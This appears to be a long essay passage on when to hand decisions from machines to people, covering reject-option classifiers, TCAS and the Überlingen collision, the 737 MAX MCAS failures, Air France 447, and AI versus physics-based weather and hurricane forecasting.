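Confidence rules are weakest on novel cases, because the machine may be confident and keep a case that should go to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novelty from ambiguity as a reason for handing over a case. In an ambiguous case, the program cannot reliably tell which answer is right, for instance because similar past cases had mixed outcomes. Most ordinary classifiers learn to tell one answer from another but not which cases are common, so they can flag ambiguity but not novelty.

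A toy program shows how this can go wrong. It estimates the probability of melanoma from a mole's width alone, was trained on moles of up to 10 millimetres, and sets the log odds of melanoma equal to the width in millimetres minus 6. A 6-millimetre mole gets a probability of 50% and an 8-millimetre one gets 88%. If someone submits a photograph of a 20-millimetre ink stain, the log odds are 14 and the program gives a probability of more than 99.999%, because its estimate keeps rising with width even beyond the range it was trained on.

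Calibration doesn't remove the problem, because it is an average over cases. A program might be 95% confident on each of 1,000 cases, and be right on 96% of the 980 familiar ones and half of the 20 novel ones. It would be right on about 951 in total, so it would look almost perfectly calibrated despite its poor accuracy on the novel cases. V(*x*) is also an average over all cases with the same prediction, so the policy in the fact-checking experiment would automate these 20 along with the rest.

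An AI's confidence can still help decide which cases to delegate after a moderate change in its inputs. When Fügener and colleagues lowered the resolution of their photographs, the AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%. Letting it delegate images to people raised accuracy to about 63% at the best confidence threshold, and almost any threshold gave higher accuracy than either the AI or the people working alone. The AI's confidence still gave some indication of which images it was getting wrong.

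Results from medical images are less reassuring. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, trained programs to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from a collection of about 101,000 photographs of the retina. Two of the programs learned when to defer, using a fixed penalty for each deferral instead of real doctors' answers. Five others used separate estimates of uncertainty, such as how much the prediction varied across slightly different versions of the same network.

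The programs that had learned to defer did poorly even on familiar images. One mostly handed over images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. On images with added noise, it tended to hand over cases it had right and keep cases it had wrong. Some of the uncertainty methods did better. The best, SWAG, samples many plausible settings of the network and measures how much the resulting answers differ.

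The researchers then tried photographs from a camera that was not in the training data. None of the programs classified these acceptably, so the researchers did not test deferral on them. The study therefore does not show whether the programs' uncertainty rose enough to send those photographs to a doctor, which is what a clinic would most want to know. It also covers only one disease and two methods of learning to defer.

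A more direct approach is to put a separate detector in front of the program, which compares each new case with the training data and stops any that look too different. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a detector works with any program but often rejects the wrong cases, because it doesn't take into account where the program makes mistakes. For example, it may stop an odd-looking photograph that the program could easily classify and let through an ordinary-looking one that is hard to classify.

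*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which can handle both ambiguous and novel cases. For each new case, the method measures how strange each possible answer would look beside past cases and keeps the answers that are not too strange. The case is ambiguous if two answers remain, and may be novel if none do. The method's guarantee on the error rate assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it is weakest when conditions have changed.

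*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) addresses the problem that simple confidence scores can fail when the experts are specialised or the data have shifted. Its method reweights known cases to find a mix on which the existing program would do well, so it offers no obvious protection against kinds of cases missing from those data.

Another option is to stop using the machine's confidence to decide how far to trust it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes that organisations blend the AI's recommendation with one from an established process. The AI's weight depends on its record, its current evidence and the risk involved. In simulations, this policy did best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high, but a simpler rule did better when the AI was persistently poor. A track record can reveal that an AI has started to fail only after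 it has made some mistakes, which is too late for a single irreversible decision.

Even when a detector correctly flags a novel case, Knight's problem remains, because people may have no track record on that case either. Testing detectors is also limited because, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, the test data must contain examples of the kind of case the system is supposed to reject. Designers can add blur or noise, or use a different camera, but they can only test for the kinds of novelty they have thought of.

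## Aircraft: collision warnings and failed sensors

The bail judges, radiologists and fact-checkers had time to look at a case before deciding, but the crews of two airliners approaching each other at cruising height may have less than a minute. Aviation authorities tell pilots in that situation to obey the collision warning system, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite.

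The machine is TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), a computer on each aircraft that works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed.

### How TCAS works

According to a guide to TCAS by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the system goes mainly by time rather than distance:

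time to closest approach in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots

Two aircraft that are 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have about 35 seconds (3,600 × 7 / 710) before they meet. At half the closing speed, they would have 71 seconds. The formula is misleading when the closing speed is very low. An aircraft one mile away that is drifting closer at 20 knots is three minutes away by this formula, but a small turn could make it dangerous at once. TCAS therefore also treats any aircraft within a fixed distance as too close, and it checks height in a similar way. It raises an alarm only if the aircraft is too close both horizontally and vertically.

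At normal cruising heights, TCAS alerts the crew to the other aircraft at about 48 seconds. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The thresholds are shorter closer to the ground, because long ones would cause too many needless alarms there. Below about 1,000 feet, TCAS issues no resolution advisories.

To choose a direction, TCAS projects both a climb and a descent and compares how much vertical separation each would give. The projection assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. With 35 seconds to go, that leaves 30 seconds of climbing, which gains at most 750 feet. The target separation at cruising height is 600 feet. A pilot who takes another ten seconds to decide gains only 500 feet and depends on the other crew reacting faster to make up the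 difference.

The two computers also coordinate. The first to detect the threat picks a direction and sends a message that restricts the other aircraft to the opposite one. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

Safety studies cited in the FAA guide estimate that TCAS reduces near-collisions by more than 90%. They also found that it would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. Ideally, pilots would override TCAS only in those cases, but they are hard to recognise in five seconds, and any mistaken override could cause the accident that TCAS would have prevented.

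### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minute before the collision.

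| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advisories: Boeing descend, Tupolev climb |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS advisory: Boeing descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not take it in |
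| 8 | TCAS advisory: Tupolev climb faster |

The Boeing crew followed TCAS and descended. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out the advisory to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev also descended, and the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing everyone on board both.

The Zurich controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and was also guiding a late arrival to another airport. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning that would have shown the conflict two and a half minutes before the collision. A German controller saw the conflict but could not get through to Zurich by telephone. The Zurich controller received no alert that TCAS had issued advisories, because the equipment did not send them to the ground automatically.

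The controller's plan came late, but it would have kept the aircraft apart if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, slightly more than the normal vertical separation of 1,000 feet. The TCAS plan would very probably have worked too if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided because the crews followed different plans. In such a case, it is more important that everyone knows whose decision to follow than that the better decision-maker is in charge.

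There were also good reasons to follow TCAS rather than the controller. TCAS gets new data every second or two and reaches both cockpits at once, whereas the controller's screen could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 16 seconds after the advisories. The BFU concluded that pilots at that point have no better basis for a decision than TCAS does.

The rules in 2002 did not make this clear. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority", and the Tupolev's operations manual described controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions. The crew were therefore roughly following their manual. The BFU listed incomplete and contradictory rules among the causes, along with the late instruction, the Tupolev's descent and the staffing in Zurich.

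Three months after the accident, the bureau recommended requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says. ICAO changed its procedures to require this unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Under the FAA's rules, a controller who hears that a crew is following an advisory must not contradict it.

Engineers also changed the software. After the Tupolev crew disobeyed its advisory, TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster, which reduced the gap between the aircraft. The program could reverse an advisory, but the conditions for doing so were too strict for two aircraft descending almost together. Version 7.1 added a reversal for that situation. It also replaced the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by changing vertical speed in the wrong direction.

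### Alarms that weigh the cost of waiting

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand and adjusted them after accidents. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory specified a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and assigned a penalty to each bad outcome, such as a collision, an unnecessary alarm or a reversed advisory. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each possible situation, it finds the action with the lowest expected penalty, assuming the best available actions are taken afterwards. The results go into a large table, which the aircraft's computer consults in flight.

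Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision does 10,000 units of harm and an alarm does 10. An alarm now would leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, for an expected harm of 10 + 1 = 11. If the system waits five seconds, there is a 95% chance that the other aircraft will level off and no alarm will be needed. If it doesn't, a late alarm will leave a 1 in 500 chance of collision, for an expected harm of 10 + 20 = 30. The expected harm of waiting is therefore 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the system should wait.

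A little later, an immediate alarm might leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision and a delayed one a 1 in 20 chance. The expected loss is then 10 + 10 = 20 for an immediate alarm and 0.05 × (10 + 500) = 25.5 for waiting, so the system should raise the alarm.

This is the expected utility calculation from the mole example, done in advance for millions of situations. People still judge how many false alarms one avoided collision is worth, but they do so in an office rather than in the cockpit. The table depends on the accuracy of the model, so it could still give a poor answer in an encounter that the model treats as nearly impossible.

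### Taking the controls

TCAS usually depends on a pilot to fly the manoeuvre, but some systems take control of the aircraft. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, introduced in 2014. It continually calculates the path the jet would follow if it pulled up now and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

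Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a collision-avoidance system that intervened early would annoy them, and they might switch it off. The designers therefore made the system wait until an alert pilot would already have acted. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. Giving the machine authority had no downside in that case because the pilot was unable to use it, and a conscious pilot can override the system.

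Garmin's Autoland applies the same idea to small civilian aircraft. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, a passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It then picks an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, and lands the plane.

Garmin's Autoland was designed mainly for incapacitated pilots. It was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025 in Colorado, and according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), both pilots were able to fly. The aircraft had lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, the pilots had put on oxygen masks, and the system had engaged automatically. Its automatic radio messages still announced that the pilot was incapacitated, and ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) included an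 FAA statement that the pilot had lost contact with controllers.

The operator said the pilots decided to leave the system on while they monitored it, ready to take over. They were in cloud and icing over mountains, they did not know why the pressure had failed, and the system did not let them keep some of the tasks for themselves. The operator has an interest in defending the crew's decision. But another pilot told AIN of hearing someone report the loss of pressure through what sounded like an oxygen mask, which supports the claim that at least one of the crew was conscious.

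The pilots' reasoning is sensible. Lack of oxygen can impair judgment before a person notices, and the pilots could not be sure that nothing else would go wrong. One of the automatic messages gave 19 minutes to landing, so they also had plenty of time to watch for mistakes, unlike the crews over Überlingen. However, the landing is very weak evidence of reliability, because even a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported that it was still the only recorded emergency use.

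### The 737 MAX and a single bad sensor

Machine authority failed badly in the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines, mounted higher and further forward than those of the previous 737. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, is too steep for the wings to produce enough lift. Near a stall, the MAX's engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allowed. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated when the pilot was flying manually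 with the flaps up and a sensor showed a high angle of attack.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* points out. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020) described the resulting loop:

1. The faulty sensor indicated a high angle of attack, and MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down.
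2. The pilot pressed a switch to move it back.
3. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset.
4. Five seconds later, the sensor still indicated a high angle, so MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, whatever position it was already in. If MCAS moves it by *m* and the pilot moves it back by *p*, then after *n* rounds it is off by

*n* × (*m* − *p*)

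With invented numbers, if *m* is 2 units and *p* is 1.5, the stabiliser is off by 4 units after eight rounds. Each round may seem manageable, but the error builds up until pulling back on the column can no longer hold the nose up. In The Seattle Times, Gates, Miletich and colleagues reported that flight data from the Lion Air crash showed a tug of war between the pilots and the system.

The pilots could have broken the loop by moving the stabiliser all the way back each time, or by switching off its electric motors and turning a wheel by hand. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motors and landed safely. But the Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS, and they had to work out what was happening while the faulty sensor set off several other warnings. The House Transportation Committee criticised Boeing for not telling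 pilots about MCAS and for removing references to it.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew did switch off the motors, but by then the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn the wheel far enough by hand. They switched the motors back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. So telling pilots about the danger was not enough, even though they could in theory still overrule the machine.

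According to Global News, US investigators found that Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed beforehand the risk of repeated activation from a bad sensor. They decided against a redesign, partly because they assumed that pilots would react in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board later called for better ways of testing such assumptions, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. A safety case depends on assumptions about how fast people react as much as on sensor failure rates, and engineers can test those assumptions by putting ordinary crews in a simulator without telling them what will fail.

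The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises, and the pilot's switch no longer resets it. A limit on how far it can move the stabiliser leaves the pilot enough control to hold the nose up. The FAA also required new training and adopted the principle that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure.

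Comparing sensors can catch errors that the confidence rules used in selective automation miss. The old MCAS had no way to check its input, just as the toy program had no way to check its near-certain classification of an ink stain as a melanoma. A second measurement of the same thing can expose the error, but with only two sensors, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. The safe response is therefore for MCAS to stop and leave the flying to the pilots.

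Extra sensors also help less if they fail together. If each of two sensors fails on one flight in 100,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight once in 10 billion flights. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice, both will fail about once in 2 million flights, which is 5,000 times as often.

### Air France 447

Such a shared failure occurred on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the readings no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

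One of the copilots pulled the nose up and mostly kept it up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The machine had detected that its inputs were unreliable and handed control to the crew, as a designer of selective automation would want. The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, and if the crew had kept the nose and engine power where they were, the aircraft would most likely have flown on safely. Instead, it stalled before they understood what was wrong.

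The warnings did not help. A stall alarm sounded for almost a minute, and neither copilot mentioned it. It later stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data. It sometimes started again when the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. A pilot who trusted the alarm at that stage could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

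Missy Cummings argues that computers should handle routine tasks with reliable sensors, and that people should take on more as uncertainty rises. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) attributes the Air France crash to pilots who lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope with the uncertainty. She holds that expertise comes from using knowledge under very different conditions, so a pilot who has dealt with many failures is more expert than one who has flown the same hours without any. This seriously complicates a rule that gives uncertain cases to humans, because the rule assumes the human is an expert, and automation may leave pilots with few failures to learn from.

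### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator now has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching, as Fitts and his colleagues had already warned. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs them when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

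Bainbridge also thought that someone who has not been running the process will struggle to understand its state when the alarm sounds. The first people to supervise an automated plant may do well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors won't have that experience.

More reliable automation makes the problem worse. If a pilot flies 800 hours a year and the automation makes an emergency handover once every 10,000 hours, the pilot will face one about every 12 years. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, most pilots will never face one in their careers. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

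None of this shows that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. If it prevents 90% of emergencies but doubles the chance that pilots mishandle the rest, accidents from these emergencies still fall by 80%. Loss of skill offsets some of the gains, and it matters most when deciding whether a human can serve as the backup.

It is also uncertain how much lost skill contributed to the Air France crash. The copilots had not trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude with unreliable airspeed, so they may never have had the skill they needed. More manual flying on ordinary trips would help pilots keep the skills they have, but it would not teach them to recognise a failure they had never seen.

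### The Hudson landing and the evidence on training

Five months earlier, another crew had handled a rare emergency well. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and both engines lost almost all thrust at under 3,000 feet. Captain Chesley Sullenberger judged that the aircraft could not reach a runway and landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people on board survived.

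Investigators later had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. Some got back to LaGuardia if they turned as soon as the birds struck, but not after a 35-second delay, which allowed for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and decide. A machine that turned at once might therefore have saved the aircraft as well as the people, but it would have had to determine within seconds that neither engine would recover and identify a clear runway.

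The Airbus's flight computers also helped. Cummings stresses that they calculated the best gliding speed and kept the aircraft trimmed, which is difficult for a pilot to do in an emergency. She also mentions a button that seals openings in the fuselage before a water landing, but the crew did not get far enough through their checklist to press it. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit ahead of its place on the checklist, which kept electricity flowing to the flight computers and preserved the stall protection that the Air France pilots had lost.

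Nobody had trained the crew to land on water after losing both engines at such a low height. They succeeded by using familiar skills such as judging a glide, much as people in Meehl's broken-leg example draw on something familiar. Their instruments were also working, and they knew almost immediately what had failed, whereas the Air France crew had to diagnose the problem at night from instruments that had just given conflicting readings.

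One famous success and one famous failure are weak evidence about pilots in general. Before 2009, other crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and flown on safely, and such flights get far less attention than crashes.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising an instrument failure. If that holds more widely, requiring pilots to do more hand-flying would address the smaller part of the problem.

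An earlier experiment by Casner's group, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), tested 18 pilots on emergencies presented either as in their regular tests or unexpectedly. The pilots did well when the presentation was familiar, but responded more slowly and less consistently when surprised. Passing a standard test may therefore show only that a pilot can carry out a procedure once someone has, in effect, told them which one to use.

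Training can be made less predictable. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues gave one group of pilots varied, unpredictable exercises and another group predictable ones. The first group did better when both faced a new problem in the simulator. The groups were small. The test also came soon after the training, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit would remain in an emergency years later.

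### Time, inputs and readiness

These cases differ in how long people had, whether the machine's information was sound and how well prepared the people were.

| Case | Time available | The machine's inputs | The people's readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | 36 seconds from the TCAS advisories | Sound | Contradictory rules; no simulator practice with TCAS for the Tupolev crew |
| Autoland in Colorado | About 19 minutes | Apparently sound | Able to fly, but facing an unexplained loss of pressure |
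| 737 MAX | Five seconds between a pilot's correction and the next MCAS command | One false reading | Little or no knowledge of MCAS before the first crash |
| Air France 447 | Under a minute before the stall | Airspeed lost, other instruments working | No training for this failure at cruising height |
| US Airways 1549 | About three and a half minutes | Sound | Experienced, with a clear idea of what had failed |

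The level of uncertainty does not predict whether the human or the machine did better. The crews over Überlingen could not be certain what the other aircraft would do, but they should still have followed the machine's instructions. The Air France crew also faced great uncertainty, and they did worse than if they had left the controls alone.

When time is short, the machine has the advantage, but only if its inputs are accurate. A fast system with a false reading makes mistakes before anyone can stop it. Extra time helps people only if they can use it to learn something. The Air France crew had more than four minutes but did not recognise the stall for most of that time.

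Bad inputs are a reason for human authority mainly when the human has other information, because someone who sees only the same false reading would make the same mistake. Both 737 MAX crews were flying in daylight and had a second angle-of-attack sensor and a view of the horizon, whereas MCAS used only a false reading from one sensor. The Air France pilots were over the ocean at night and depended on instruments, but the ones showing the angle of the nose and the engine power still worked.

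Readiness is the easiest of the three to improve and to check in advance. An airline can test a sample of its crews with surprise failures in a simulator and count how many respond correctly in time. If most do not, the designer should not rely on crews as the backup, even if they have formal authority. For example, when the airspeed readings disagree in steady cruise, the computers could hold the current pitch and engine power while the crew work out what has happened, instead of disconnecting and leaving the crew to fly at once.

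## Hurricanes and record-breaking weather

Emergencies like the loss of airspeed over the Atlantic are too rare for researchers to calculate error rates for pilots or computers. Weather is a better test of whether machines get worse, and people more useful, as cases become rarer. Forecasters make new predictions several times a day, the outcomes are known within days, and researchers can sort the cases by rarity, from ordinary afternoons to record-breaking heat.

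Physics-based models solve equations for how wind, heat and moisture move through the atmosphere, which takes hours on a supercomputer. AI models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change, and can then produce a forecast in minutes. Human forecasters weigh the output of both kinds of model, along with observations, and issue the official forecast. Their results therefore show how well people forecast with the help of machines rather than alone.

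### Forecast error and skill

The US National Hurricane Center predicts the position and maximum wind speed of storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific up to five days ahead. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the centre's 2025 forecasts with its later reconstruction of each storm. Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and intensity error is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual wind speeds.

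Some storms are harder to predict than others, so the centre also calculates skill, the percentage improvement on a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts is a statistical model that uses the behavior of past storms and the current storm's motion, but no data on the surrounding atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 48-hour forecasts were off by an average of 53.4 nautical miles and the baseline by 190.6. The official forecasts' skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72%.

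The centre used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time that year. This table gives average Atlantic track errors in nautical miles, with every method tested on the same forecasts. The corrected consensus blends several models according to their past performance and adjusts for their biases.

| Hours ahead | Official forecast | Google DeepMind (AI) | Corrected consensus | European model (physics) | American model (physics) |
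|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 37.8 | 46.0 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 78.9 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 126.2 | 221.3 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 174.5 | 362.3 |

The official forecast beat most of the other guidance. Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's model as slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. That seems an understatement, since its errors were 15% to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. However, the Atlantic season had only 13 named storms, and the model was not available for the first two. Successive forecasts of the same storm also tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. DeepMind's model did better in the eastern Pacific too, where its track errors at four days were 27% smaller than the official ones.

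Forecasters did better on intensity. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's average error was within 1.5 knots of the official forecast's at every lead time, and in the eastern Pacific the official forecast had the smaller error at every lead time.

DeepMind has continued to lead in forecasting storm tracks. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results up to 6 September 2026, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. DeepMind's track errors were smaller than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, where the corrected consensus did best. These figures come mostly from the Pacific. According to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026), the Atlantic had only one hurricane all year, in October. The figures also leave out Hurricane Polo,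 which formed on 20 September and had the second-lowest central pressure on record in the eastern Pacific.

Forecasters who could consult DeepMind's forecasts predicted hurricane tracks less accurately than DeepMind alone, much as clinicians who could depart from a statistical rule did worse than the rule alone. Part of the gap is deliberate, because the centre gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady for officials deciding whether to evacuate whole coastlines. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the smaller average error, but its predicted track swung back and forth. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Averaging the errors of separate forecasts does not measure how consistent they are from one to the next.

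### Rapid intensification

Hurricane forecasters worry most about rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum winds within 24 hours. It can turn a moderate storm into a catastrophic one after residents have decided to stay at home. If human forecasters help most with unusual cases, they should help predict rapid intensification.

Cangialosi and colleagues measure success with the critical success index:

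critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

For storms that rapidly intensified at some point in 2023–25, the official forecasts had a higher index than the model guidance in both oceans and predicted a larger share of the rapid intensification episodes. This is fairly good evidence that forecasters improve on the guidance in difficult cases. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the centre did not use AI models until 2025, so the guidance that forecasters beat was mainly physics-based and statistical.

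Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 DeepMind's model gave better probabilities of rapid intensification than the other models two to three days ahead, but struggled at short range. Some of the difference may come from information that forecasters have and the model lacks. The model starts from a global picture of the atmosphere, whereas forecasters may have fresh measurements from an aircraft inside the storm. Those measurements should help most over the next few hours and matter less by the third day.

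The most dangerous Atlantic storm of 2025 was Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica with winds of 185 miles per hour. It was a Category 5 storm, the highest of the five categories of hurricane strength. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence, about three days ahead, that Melissa would intensify rapidly. It was the first time the centre had predicted Category 5 for a storm that had only just become a hurricane. A week before landfall the models had disagreed about where Melissa would go, and KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) credits DeepMind with getting both its path and its strength right. The main American physics-based model predicted that the storm would turn away earlier than it did. In this case a model that had learned from past data forecast an extreme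 event correctly, though the centre's science officer, Wallace Hogsett, warned against reading much into one storm.

Other AI models did much worse on intensity. The European forecasting centre's AI model made excellent track forecasts in 2025 but had no skill at forecasting intensity. Local 10 attributes this largely to its training data, which were too coarse to show how strong past hurricanes were. DeepMind's engineers had added a separate archive of storm intensities to theirs. The European centre's physics-based model also had little or no skill on intensity, so even a model that solves the right equations can fail at this if its grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core.

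### Weather beyond the training data

Melissa was extreme, but the archives contain other Category 5 storms. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used weather more extreme than any in the models' training data for that place and time of year.

The researchers divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into grid cells a quarter of a degree across. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the period mainly used to train the AI models. Anything beyond those limits in the test year counted as a record. For 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells and on several days, so there were far fewer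 independent events than records.

The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, and the physics-based model was HRES, the European centre's high-resolution forecast. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, although Pangu-Weather was less accurate on temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate than every AI model at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and made hot ones too cool, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

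This evidence that machines fail on rare cases may be weaker than it looks, because it comes from judging forecasts only by what happened on extreme days. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose each day has a 10% chance of reaching 44°C and otherwise reaches 34°C, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. One forecaster always predicts the average, 35°C, and another always predicts 44°C.

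| Daily forecast | Mean squared error, all days | Mean squared error, 44°C days only |
|---|---|---|
| 35°C | 9 | 81 |
| 44°C | 90 | 0 |

A forecaster who predicts heat every day looks perfect if the test includes only hot days, because the test never counts false alarms. The hurricane centre's result on rapid intensification has a mild form of the same weakness. It covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it leaves out false alarms about other storms.

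The dilemma matters for AI models because engineers usually train them to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead computes one possible course of the weather, which can include an extreme.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they reported errors over all days as well as on record days. They also compared how many of each model's predicted records came true with how many actual records it predicted. In a further test limited to cases where both HRES and the version of GraphCast used for live forecasting had predicted a record, HRES still performed better on the records.

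Even so, their conclusion depends on how one scores the forecasts. Zhang is also a co-author of a later study, by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which used weather from 2022 and added a newer AI model, Aurora. Their rates work out as follows for every 100 heat records that occurred:

| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
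|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught about twice as many records as Aurora but raised about nine times as many false alarms. If those were the only two choices, HRES would have the lower expected loss whenever a missed record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres might well accept the extra false alarms, but a power company that has to buy expensive reserves at each warning might not.

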